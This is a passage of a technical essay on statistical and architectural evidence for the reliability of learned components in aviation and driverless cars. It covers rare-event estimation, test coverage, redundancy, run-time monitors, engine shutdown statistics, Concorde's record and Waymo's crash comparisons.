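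To get reference values, the researchers ran the models on about four billion random inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with only about 65,000 runs. This check suits a claim about rare events because the reference values are themselves rare-event probabilities. It is weak at the bottom of the range, where four billion inputs would produce a given token only about four times. Unlike aircraft testers, the researchers could also run the actual model and define the input distribution themselves.

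*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) examines how larger models respond to harmful requests. For each request in a small test, the researchers estimated the probability of a particular harmful response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added requests, so they could extrapolate the trend to wider use. They checked their forecasts against up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had used to make them. The results support extrapolating that far for the behaviours they tested, as long as users' real requests resemble those in the test.

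### Covering the domain

Since an estimate can be wrong when the testers never visit part of the domain, it makes sense to check which parts they have visited. EASA's guidance asks for test data that cover the whole ODD with the necessary completeness, but doesn't say how to show this. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, propose dividing the ODD into cells and requiring at least one test in every relevant cell. Their method has five steps:

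1. Combine parameters that describe nearly the same thing, such as the type and intensity of rain.
2. Work out how the remaining parameters depend on one another.
3. Exclude combinations that are impossible or pose no danger.
4. Divide each parameter into intervals, with finer ones where safety is more sensitive.
5. List the cells that contain no test, create scenarios for them and repeat.

They tried it on VerticalCAS, a system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five parameters gave about 55 million cells. The researchers treated the system's previous advisory as irrelevant and assumed that the other aircraft flew level, which left 192,000. They then excluded encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart or were too far apart vertically to meet in time, which left 76,416. Ten seconds before the closest approach, for instance, an aircraft that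 climbs or descends at 3,200 feet per minute can cover only 533 feet.

Data from earlier simulations filled only 2,001 of the 76,416 cells, or 2.6%, although the data set had 1.97 million rows. About 900,000 rows spread evenly at random would have been enough to fill every cell. The number of test points is therefore a very poor guide to coverage. The list of empty cells is the most useful result, because it shows testers which conditions a proposal for importance sampling has left out.

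Stefani and colleagues say that cutting 192,000 cells to 76,416, a 60% reduction, discards no safety-relevant combination. This is doubtful for aircraft that are moving apart, because a wrong advisory could turn one of them back towards the other. The much larger earlier reduction, from 55 million cells, is not supported by a proof. It leaves out the climbs and descents of other aircraft, and it leaves out the previous advisory, which can affect the next one, as it did in the ACAS Xu networks. Both simplifications are reasonable in a small demonstration, but an applicant would have to justify them.

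For larger domains, the researchers suggest that an authority could also let applicants exclude improbable cells. The authority would then need to limit their total probability, because a million cells with a probability of 10⁻⁹ each would together make up 0.1% of operation. Adding five parameters with ten intervals each would increase the number of cells from 76,416 to 7.6 billion.

The researchers accept that coverage is necessary but not sufficient. A system that fails in 1% of the encounters in a cell has a 99% chance of passing a single test there. Coverage also counts every cell equally, however often its conditions occur, so full coverage doesn't give a failure probability. The check also can't reveal a condition that isn't among the parameters.

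### A proposed certificate for learned systems

Levy and Perl want authorities to approve learned systems by a two-stage statistical procedure. The authority first publishes an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs to which it applies. The developer then shows by sampling that the system meets the limit. The first stage is sensible because it separates a value judgement from a measurement and prevents a developer from choosing the limit after seeing the results, but the second stage has difficulties.

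There, they propose a method called RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment). For one image that the network classifies correctly, it works like this:

1. Create many slightly altered copies of the image within the permitted range.
2. Run the network on each copy and record its highest confidence score for any wrong answer.
3. Test whether these scores follow a normal distribution.
4. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (a Box–Cox transformation) and test again.
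5. Fit a normal distribution, and calculate how much of it lies above the score at which the wrong answer would win.

The fitted curve lets the developer estimate a failure probability without having seen any failures. An extension called gRoMA repeats the process for many images of one class, such as pedestrians, averages the results, and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

Levy and Perl report two checks of RoMA against exact calculations. On the small ACAS Xu networks, RoMA's estimates were within one percentage point of the exact values and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. For a language model reading text with typing errors, RoMA estimated that 94.44% and 93.94% of the answers would stay the same, and the true values were 94.61% and 93.84%. The second result is encouraging because scores in that kind of test often fail the check for normality.

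Both checks concern fairly common failures. An estimate of 10⁻⁹ would also be within one percentage point of a true failure probability of 0.5%, although it would be too low by a factor of five million. The test for normality is unlikely to reveal such an error, because it mostly compares the middle of the fitted curve with the data. A probability of 10⁻⁹ lies about six standard deviations from the mean, and 1,000 samples from a normal distribution rarely include one beyond four. If one altered copy in 10,000 makes the network fail outright, a sample of 1,000 copies has a 90% chance of containing none of them. The fitted curve could then give 10⁻⁹ when the true value is at least 10⁻⁴, much as a single curve hid the gusty landings.

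If the scores still don't look normal after rescaling, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the range of inputs until they do, or checking every input if the range is small enough. Narrowing is acceptable only if the authority excludes the omitted inputs from the approval. Otherwise, the developer could leave out of the test the conditions in which the network behaves unpredictably.

Their worked example is an automatic braking system for cars with a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. It describes the procedure without reporting any measurements, and three problems would arise if somebody carried it out:

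- RoMA gives a probability per altered image, not per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so if every wrong image counted as a failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. Combining several images would loosen this limit, as it did for the sign detector, provided that the errors don't cluster.
- The procedure starts only from images that the network classifies correctly. A network that missed 10% of pedestrians could still get an excellent score on the other 90%.
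- The margin from Hoeffding's inequality must itself be below the limit, which at 10⁻⁹ takes far more images than anyone could collect.

The method could support much looser limits. About 26,000 independent images are enough for a margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, so a developer could use it to show that small disturbances change a network's answer only a few per cent of the time. The developer would have to measure the errors on undisturbed images separately and add them to that figure.

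## Redundancy, run-time monitors and fallback systems

Direct evidence about a learned component will rarely support a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, so engineers usually try to reach the target through the system's architecture. They combine parts with modest failure rates so that the system fails only if several of them fail together. As with the two hydraulic systems in the earlier fault tree, multiplying the parts' failure probabilities is valid only if the parts fail independently.

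### Failures with a shared cause

Suppose an aircraft has two channels, each failing 10⁻⁵ times per hour, and crashes only if both fail on the same one-hour flight. If the channels fail independently, the probability of a crash is 10⁻¹⁰. If 1% of each channel's failures come from a cause that defeats both, it is about 10⁻⁷, a thousand times as high. With λ for the failure rate of one channel and β for the share of its failures that have a common cause,

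$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta\lambda + \big((1-\beta)\lambda\big)^2$$

The first term is 10⁻⁷ in this example and the second is about 10⁻¹⁰. A third channel with the same weakness would reduce only the second term. To meet a limit of 10⁻⁹, no more than about one failure in 11,000 could have a common cause.

Testing can't realistically show that the share is so small. By the 3/*n* rule, testers would need to see about 33,000 failures of one channel, none of them shared. At 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, that would take 3.3 billion hours, slightly longer than testing the whole system directly.

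A long test can also be misleading. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, an earlier version of their paper on testing, Butler and Finelli (1991) consider programs that each fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour but fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour. A hundred years of testing would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, so the testers might wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

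They accept that physical hardware faults can reasonably be assumed independent if the units have separate housings and power supplies and good shielding. Design errors come from human reasoning, and no physical law prevents two people from making the same mistake. In their example, three programs vote once a second, and each has a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per vote. Assuming independence gives about 10⁻⁸ system failures per hour. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from zero to 10⁻² per hour.

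### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, separate teams write several programs from the same specification, and the system uses the answer that most of them give. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more, comparing their answers with those of a well-tested reference program.

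The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure probability was 0.0007 per test. But they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. The predictions below are calculated from each program's failure count.

| | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on which two or more programs failed | about 127 | 1,255 |
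| Joint failures of one particular pair | 0.3 | 323 |
| Average failure probability of three programs that vote | about 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two programs in the second row came from different universities. One failed on 323 inputs, and the other also failed on all of them.

Some programmers had made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Programs with quite different faults also sometimes failed on the same inputs.

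The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed the method at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and his former students. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process with diversity requirements, communication protocols and rules that isolate the teams. The critics argued that the experiment had lacked these controls, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the task was too small for real diversity. They also said a UCLA study of six programs had found different results.

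Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered each point:

- **Discipline.** They had isolated the programmers as the UCLA researchers had, and some worked 3,000 miles apart. All the correlated failures involved programs from both universities.
- **Testing.** The students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance cases. The results were at least as reliable as those of the UCLA studies that had published failure rates.
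- **Size.** UCLA's specification was longer (64 pages against 6) because it prescribed algorithms and data structures, which leaves less room for diversity.
- **Different results.** The UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code. It hadn't tested whether the programs failed on the same inputs.

Knight and Leveson also cited a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. This is the strongest part of their reply, because the NASA programmers used a process close to UCLA's and one of the critics took part in the study. It remains uncertain how often large programs written by professional teams would fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to the program they studied.

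Redundancy was still useful. Voting among three programs cut the average failure probability about 17-fold in their experiment and 30-fold in NASA's. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction in the first experiment would have been more than 600-fold. Multiplying the individual failure probabilities would therefore have greatly overstated the system's reliability.

N-version programming has become topical again because language models have made extra versions easy to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun generating many programs from one specification. Programs from a single model may well contain the same mistakes, so developers would have to measure how often they fail together, as Knight and Leveson did.

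### Networks trained separately

Because a second copy of a network repeats its errors, developers can instead train another network with different starting values, a different structure or different images. Even if the two training runs have nothing in common, the networks' failures will usually be correlated, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the chance that a newly trained network fails on input *x*. For two networks from separate runs,

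$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \sum_{x} \Pr(x)\,\theta(x)^2 = \bar\theta^{\,2} + \operatorname{Var}(\theta)$$

where θ̄ is the average failure probability and Var(θ) measures how much the difficulty varies between inputs. The two networks fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

The following invented figures show the effect for two sign detectors:

| Encounters with a sign | Share | One detector misses | Both miss |
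|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.01% | 0.000001% |
| Hard | 1% | 50% | 25% |
| All | 100% | 0.51% | 0.25% |

If the two detectors failed independently, they would both miss the same sign 0.0026% of the time. The actual rate is nearly a hundred times as high, and adding the second detector only halves the number of missed signs.

Networks trained on the same images also share the gaps in those images. Cima and colleagues distinguish isolated errors, which may disappear if a single pixel changes, from errors in regions where training data were scarce or the task is harder. They apply this distinction to successive images, but it also helps in choosing a second network. Training the second network from different starting values might move the isolated errors, but it won't supply missing pictures of low sun on a wet surface. New images or a different kind of sensor might fill that gap.

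Developers can at least measure how often two ordinary networks misread the same images. Two networks that each misread about 1% of 10,000 independent images make about 100 errors each, and they would share about one if their errors were independent. If they share 40, the second network can correct at most 60% of the first one's errors. This measurement is feasible only because the networks fail often. It can't establish a joint failure rate of 10⁻⁹, and it covers only conditions that appear in the test images.

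### What a monitor has to catch

A run-time monitor checks a component during operation and hands over to a fallback if it detects a problem. Suppose a learned component fails dangerously once in 1,000 hours. If the monitor catches 99% of the failures and the fallback always works, 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour remain. More generally, if the component fails at a rate λ, the monitor catches a share *c* of the failures and the fallback fails with probability *q* when called, then

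$$\text{dangerous failures per hour} = \lambda\,\big[(1-c) + c\,q\big]$$

| Failures that the monitor misses | Calls on which the fallback fails | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | None | 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | None | 10⁻⁹ |

If a component fails once per 1,000 hours and the system's target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the monitor may miss only one component failure in a million, even with a perfect fallback. By the 3/*n* rule, demonstrating this takes about 3 million independent component failures, with the monitor catching every one. Normal operation would take 3 billion hours to produce that many failures, which is as long as it would take to demonstrate 10⁻⁹ without the monitor.

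Testers could provoke failures much faster in a simulator, but they would have to show that the simulated failures resemble real ones. Hours in which the component works correctly don't help to estimate *c*, because *c* depends only on what the monitor does when the component fails. A monitor that is right 99.99% of the time could still be wrong on exactly the inputs where the network fails.

Testing can support more modest claims. If a monitor catches all 300 independent failures in a test, testers can be 95% confident that it catches at least 99% of such failures. If the component fails at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour and the fallback is very reliable, this supports a system failure rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, the limit for a major failure condition.

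### Ways to detect a failure

Monitors differ in what they check, and this determines which failures they can miss.

| Monitor | What it checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-domain detector | Whether the input resembles the conditions covered in development | An error on an ordinary-looking input |
| Uncertainty estimate | How reliable the output is likely to be | A confident error |
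| Cross-check | Whether another sensor or program agrees | A cause that affects both |
| Safety limits | Whether the aircraft is within safe bounds | A hazard that the limits don't describe |

The simplest out-of-domain detectors measure properties such as an image's brightness or contrast and compare them with the ranges in the ODD. They can miss an out-of-domain image if it is processed before the check. Cima and colleagues give the example of software that brightens a very dark image until its average brightness is normal, although the image may still contain less information than one taken in good light.

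Another type of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on images from the ODD, it should reconstruct similar images well, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Detectors of unfamiliar images do not address errors within the ODD. If 90% of the monitored network's failures occur on familiar-looking images, even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images catches only 10% of the failures.

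Uncertainty estimates can also cover conditions inside the ODD. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) propose one for a self-parking car in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*. They use hazard analysis and fault trees to identify conditions that could stop the car from detecting a pedestrian, such as fog, rain or poor light. A Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, combines these conditions with uncertainty about the model and its data. In operation, the car measures the conditions and calculates expected performance and variance.

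The score can warn of trouble before an error occurs, but its accuracy depends on the list of conditions and the probabilities assigned to them. The researchers also use a learning program to refine the ODD's limits from simulations. In their published example, two of the learned rules contradict each other for some conditions in dry weather at 60 km/h, with one placing the car inside its ODD and the other outside. Engineers would have to catch such conflicts before a monitor could use the rules.

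The sign detector's output could be compared with an airport map that records the position of every sign. This cross-check could catch an error even if nobody knew why the network had made it. Glare doesn't affect the map, so the two sources have different weaknesses. However, the map would not include temporary signs, and the comparison would be useless if the aircraft's position were wrong.

Designers can combine several checks. Cima and colleagues describe an automated taxiing system in which a network finds the runway centreline. The system's monitor stops the aircraft if navigation sensors place it too far to one side, if the output of a conventional image-processing program differs significantly from the network's, or if an autoencoder flags the image as unfamiliar. The system's designers did not trust the autoencoder to enforce safety, but Cima and colleagues give such detectors a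 larger role because a network's performance guarantee applies only to inputs from the right distribution. They therefore want the detector to undergo a statistical analysis similar to the network's.

### A simple channel that takes over

ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for drones, describes a design in which a monitor checks a complex function and a switch transfers control to a simpler recovery function when necessary. If engineers can analyse the monitor, the switch and the recovery function thoroughly, they may need to know much less about the complex function.

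Engineers can quantify the reliability of such a design with the argument from possible perfection, which multiplies the complex channel's failure probability by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood extend the argument to failure rates, using the example of control computers that must finish their calculations on time. Channel A runs all the software, and tests establish how often it is late. Channel B runs only the critical software on a simple schedule, and analysis is meant to show that it is never late. Burns and Littlewood prove that the rate at which A is late, multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect, is an upper limit on how often the whole system is late.

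A's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that B is imperfect because B's design is either perfect or not. Once A's failure rate is known, learning that B is imperfect does not help predict when A will fail. The bound is also conservative, since it assumes that an imperfect B is late whenever A is. If A is late once in 10,000 hours and the chance that B is imperfect is 1 in 1,000, the system is late at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Burns and Littlewood think a real system can achieve a lower rate.

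The chance of imperfection depends on expert judgement, and analysis that looks conclusive can be wrong. In 1994, researchers published a proof about message delays on a network used in cars. Manufacturers relied on the proof for at least 20 million vehicles before someone found a flaw in it in 2007. The flaw apparently caused no missed deadlines, but it shows why an assessor shouldn't set the chance of imperfection to zero.

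The result also covers only late answers, not wrong ones. Engineers can define "on time" exactly and analyse a simple program against that definition, but they can't do the same for reading signs. A simple channel for the sign detector would have to do something other than read signs, such as stop the aircraft.

### Safety nets

A safety net is an architecture for a network that has to reproduce a complete table of correct answers. The corrections that Christensen and colleagues stored for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, in their paper of August 2026, belong to such nets. In flight, a net works as follows:

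1. The system rounds the current situation to the nearest point in the table.
2. If that point is among the stored errors, the system uses the stored advice.
3. Otherwise it uses the network's advice.

This avoids the difficulty with ordinary monitors because the developers have a complete list of the network's errors. Even a poor network gives correct advice at every point once the corrections are applied, though its list of corrections is longer.

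| | System that advises turns | System that advises climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the table | 2.2 million | 36 million |
| Points that the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time on one workstation | 77 hours | 269 hours |

Both nets fit in the memory of a current flight computer with 512 MB, and on the workstation they produced an output in less than 0.1 milliseconds. Christensen and colleagues compare their memory use with that of the full collision-avoidance system, which needs 4 GiB or more for its tables. This comparison favors the nets, because the simplified systems cover far fewer situations. For example, the one that advises turns assumes that both aircraft always fly at 200 feet per second.

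A plain table would be smaller than either net. The system rounds every situation to a point on a regular grid, so the table needs to store only one piece of advice per point. At one byte each, that takes about 2 MiB for the first system and 35 MiB for the second, compared with 4.8 and 223 MiB for the nets. More compact storage could reduce the second net to an estimated 20 MiB, but it would shrink the table as well. A net might save memory in the full-size system, where a single part of the table could have over a billion points, but the study didn't include a net of that size.

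The guarantee doesn't apply between grid points, where the original system interpolates but the net rounds. It also shows only that the system agrees with the table, so an unsafe entry would remain unsafe.

### False alarms and missing fallbacks

Almost any monitor will catch more failures if engineers make it more sensitive, but it will also raise more false alarms. Suppose the monitor in the earlier example checks the component once a second and raises a false alarm on one check in 10,000. That is one false alarm about every three hours, or 360 for each real failure.

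False alarms can be dangerous because each one calls the fallback. If the fallback fails once in 1,000 calls, false alarms alone cause 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, which makes the total rate of dangerous failures more than 30 times what it would be without them. To keep their contribution below 10⁻⁹ per hour with the same fallback, the monitor would have to raise fewer than one false alarm per million hours.

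When the fallback is a pilot, frequent false alarms also add to the crew's workload and can lead them to ignore warnings. Christensen and colleagues cite unnecessary alerts from the current airliner collision-avoidance system as one reason for developing its successor.

Detecting a failure is useful only if the system can then enter a safe state. Knight and Leveson mention a Swedish railway control system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and a lasting disagreement disconnected the system, but the aircraft could still fly and land using backup procedures. Neither system had to determine which program was right.

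A car or a taxiing aircraft can similarly stop, but Cima and colleagues point out that a motorway or runway may be a bad place to do so. They think finding a safe recovery may be the hardest part of the whole design. The monitor can be just as hard to build. A monitor would need to detect an aircraft itself to establish that a traffic detector had missed it, and the developers might do better to put the extra effort into the original detector. Cima and colleagues also warn that switching between controllers can introduce new and unexpected behaviour.

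Even a perfect monitor doesn't make a failed component work, and some functions can't stop partway through. An airliner about to touch down in thick fog still needs guidance for the last few seconds. Its designers must therefore provide another channel that can finish the landing, and their calculation again depends on how often both channels fail together.

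## What service records can show

An airliner with two engines can fly on one, so its safety far from land depends on how rarely both fail on the same flight. Authorities have a large service record to use in calculating that risk. For two-engine aircraft, the FAA's *AC 120-42B* (2008) defines extended operations, or ETOPS, as flights that go more than 60 minutes from an adequate airport at single-engine speed. The FAA first allowed them under a formal programme in 1985 (FAA 2003).

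### Engines over the ocean

Approval depends on how often the engines stop in flight. The rate is a 12-month rolling average over all aircraft in the world with the same combination of airframe and engine. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*, part of its design rules for airliners, sets the limits:

| Longest approved diversion on one engine | Shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine hours | Shutdowns expected in 250,000 engine hours at the limit |
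|---|---|---|
| 120 minutes | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| 180 minutes | 0.02 | 5 |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The limit of 0.05 is provisional. A manufacturer that relies on it must list corrective actions that would bring the rate down to 0.02.

EASA's *General Considerations* explains how such limits follow from a safety target. Modern jets had about 0.3 fatal accidents per million flying hours from all causes, and EASA allots a hundredth of that, 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, to losing all thrust through independent engine failures. At the 180-minute limit, each engine stops 2 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour. Either engine can fail first, and the other must then run for up to three hours:

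$$2 \times (2 \times 10^{-5}) \times (2 \times 10^{-5} \times 3) = 2.4 \times 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}$$

This is just within the target. For longer diversions, EASA tightens the target to 10⁻⁹ and uses a more detailed formula. The formula assumes that engines fail at half the average rate in cruise and at twice the average rate when one engine has to run alone at high power. On a 20-hour flight with a 10-hour diversion, a shutdown rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours then gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

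Engineers measure only the shutdown rate and calculate the double-failure rate from it. A fleet with a shutdown rate at the limit for 180-minute approval would have about 100 shutdowns in a year of five million engine hours, enough to determine the rate to within about 20%. To show a double-failure rate of 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour directly, the fleet would need 1.25 billion flight hours without a double failure. Multiplying the probabilities of the two engine failures avoids the need for that much flying, but it is valid only if the failures are independent. If one engine failure in 1,000 led to the loss of the other engine from the same cause, that would add 4 × 10⁻⁸ double failures per flight hour, about 17 times the calculated rate.

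EASA acknowledges that most accidents involving the engines have had other causes, such as crew errors, shared causes and engines that burst. One precaution is a requirement for procedures that prevent mechanics from making the same mistake on both engines. EASA's *Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-12 (C)* (2025) reproduces this requirement and would move the maintenance rules for these flights to another set of regulations.

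The FAA normally requires 250,000 engine hours of experience. EASA normally asks for 100,000 hours and 12 months of service for a new engine, or 50,000 hours and 12 months for one derived from an approved design. These are small samples. An engine with twice the shutdown rate allowed for 180-minute approval would average about four shutdowns in 100,000 hours, but it would have a 24% chance of no more than two, the number expected at the allowed rate. The authorities therefore also examine the cause of each shutdown and whether the manufacturer has corrected it.

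A manufacturer can also get approval before an aircraft enters service. Under EASA's version of this route, the manufacturer runs a deliberately unbalanced engine through 3,000 simulated flights and three long diversions, among other tests. Even if each simulated flight counted as ten hours, completing them without a shutdown would show only that the shutdown rate is below about 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is five times the 180-minute limit. The approval must therefore rest mainly on the design and on experience with similar engines. Under the FAA's rules, the manufacturer must then track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine hours.

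Exceeding the limit on the engine shutdown rate doesn't automatically end an approval. The FAA requires manufacturers to report on the world fleet every month (or every quarter once the rate is satisfactory) and to give airlines instructions for keeping the rate within the limit. EASA says exceeding the limit may not by itself lead to action, because one shutdown in a small fleet can produce a high rate. A single serious event can require correction even when the rate is acceptable. An airline whose engines show a sustained adverse trend must immediately investigate with its aviation authority, which may restrict the airline's flights. EASA can also order design changes for the whole fleet.

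### One crash in 90,000 flights

Concorde entered airline service in January 1976 and had no fatal accident for more than 24 years. On 25 July 2000, one caught fire during take-off from Paris and crashed, killing 113 people. The fleet had made roughly 90,000 flights.

| | Before the crash | After the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0 | about 11 |
| Upper bound at 95% confidence | 33 | 53 |

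Measured by fatal accidents per flight, Concorde went in one day from the safest airliner to one of the least safe. Newer conventional jets had about one fatal accident per million flights or fewer. The upper bound on Concorde's accident rate changed much less. The day before the crash, the 3/*n* rule would have given an upper bound of 33 fatal accidents per million flights, so the crash was consistent with the statistics. Although Concorde's record covered 24 years, it was short. It contained about 90,000 flights, which a thousand short-haul jets that each fly five times a day make in 18 days.

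Engineers then lined the fuel tanks and fitted stronger tyres. Flights resumed in November 2001 and ended in 2003, too soon for the modified aircraft to build up a useful service record.

### Driverless cars

The largest service record of learned components comes from road vehicles. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. The US traffic death rate was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so the 3/*n* rule gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

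Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost 275 million miles. In September 2026 Waymo reported more than 270 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up to the end of June. Its comparison with human drivers works as follows:

1. Waymo counts the crashes it has to report to the US road safety agency, whoever was at fault.
2. It calculates a human crash rate from police reports and mileage in the same counties, using only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways.
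3. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.
4. It raises the human rate for injury crashes to allow for those that nobody reports to the police.

The comparison below uses figures to March 2026, by which time Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles. The counts are calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals allow for chance variation in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

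| Crash outcome | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | about 156 | 863 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 66 | 371 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 50 | 94% | 82–99% |

By June the reduction in serious crashes was 95%, according to Waymo. If the human rate stayed the same, that implies only about three crashes, compared with about 61 expected at the human rate.

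A peer-reviewed study by Kusano and colleagues (2025) covered 56 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries. At the human rate above, that is about two serious crashes where 13 would be expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could have been anywhere from roughly 44% to 98%. Later data have narrowed that range considerably, although not all of Waymo's updates are peer reviewed.

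The average reduction hides large differences between types of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. The car in front may be unable to prevent some rear-end crashes.

### Which severities the data can resolve

The evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than average drivers on the same kinds of street is strong. For serious crashes it is strong overall but not in every city:

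| Area | Waymo miles to March 2026 | Serious crashes expected from human drivers | Waymo's serious crashes | Chance of so few at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 67 million | 29.5 | 2 | Practically nil |
| Phoenix | 81 million | 9.7 | 1 | 0.07% |
| Los Angeles | 52 million | 7.8 | 0 | 0.04% |
| Austin | 16 million | 2.7 | 0 | 7% |
| Atlanta | 5 million | 1.2 | 0 | 29% |

Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. In Atlanta, average human drivers would also have had a 29% chance of having no serious crashes.

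The data can't yet show whether Waymo's fatality rate is lower than that of human drivers. At the human rate Kalra and Paddock used, there would be about three deaths in 270 million miles, and a fleet that was twice as safe would have one or two. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. Even if that were the only fatal crash involving a Waymo, the upper bound on the fleet's fatality rate would be about 1.8 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate. One could reasonably object that no driver in the Waymo's place could have avoided the crash, but leaving out such crashes would require leaving them out of the human rate too, which is hard to do with police data.

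The cars' service record is far too short to show that a system meets aircraft targets. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, 270 million miles is 18 million hours. Even without any failure, a record of that length would support a claimed failure rate of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, nearly 170 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. The record also covers the complete system of sensors, networks and conventional software, so it gives no failure rate for any one network.

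The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones, and many cars without modern safety equipment. Waymo reasonably defends the average as the right basis for estimating its effect on today's roads. An authority might prefer to compare Waymo's taxis with a sober, attentive driver in a new car, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive. The human crash rate is also calculated from annual mileage, so it can't be adjusted for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. If Waymo's taxis do a larger share of their driving at night than people do, the comparison understates their advantage.

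Quartz (2026) reports that analysts have two reservations: the cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, and catastrophic crashes are rare. These limit what can be concluded from the record, but they do not cast doubt on the reduction in injuries.

### Software updates

A service record combines data from every version of the system used while it was collected. One example on Waymo's data page uses 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles, or 0.48 per million. By March 2026 the total was about 66 in 220.6 million miles, which leaves about 32 in the later 149.5 million, or 0.21 per million. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, so the overall average of 0.30 doesn't describe the fleet in either period. The cause could be better software, easier streets or a change in which crashes Waymo counts.

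Here the change was for the better, but an update can also make a system worse. Waymo drives about 4 million miles a week, or 17 million a month. Suppose it installed a new version on every car, and analysts looked at the first month:

- If the new version doubled the rate of injury crashes, there would be about 24 instead of 12, which they would probably notice.
- If it had as many serious crashes as human drivers, there would be about four, against an expected 0.2 for the old version. They would probably notice that too.
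- If it only doubled the rate of serious crashes, there would be a chance of roughly 70% that none happened in the month, compared with roughly 80% for the old version. They couldn't tell the two apart.

Monitoring can reveal a disastrous update fairly quickly, but only through the crashes it causes. It can't confirm that a new version has kept the old version's rate of serious crashes.

When a manufacturer modifies an engine, EASA gives partial credit for experience with the earlier design, depending on how much the two designs have in common. This works because engineers can say which parts have changed and what those parts affect. Developers could make a similar argument for a small change to conventional software, but the argument is much weaker for a retrained neural network, since any of its outputs may have changed. The hardware changes too. In July 2026, Waymo was starting to drive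 its sixth-generation system on a new model of car, with a specialist on board.

### New cities and weather

Waymo's latest safety data cover five metropolitan areas. The company also carries the public in Houston, Dallas and Nashville, and in July it was preparing to start driverless operation in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa.

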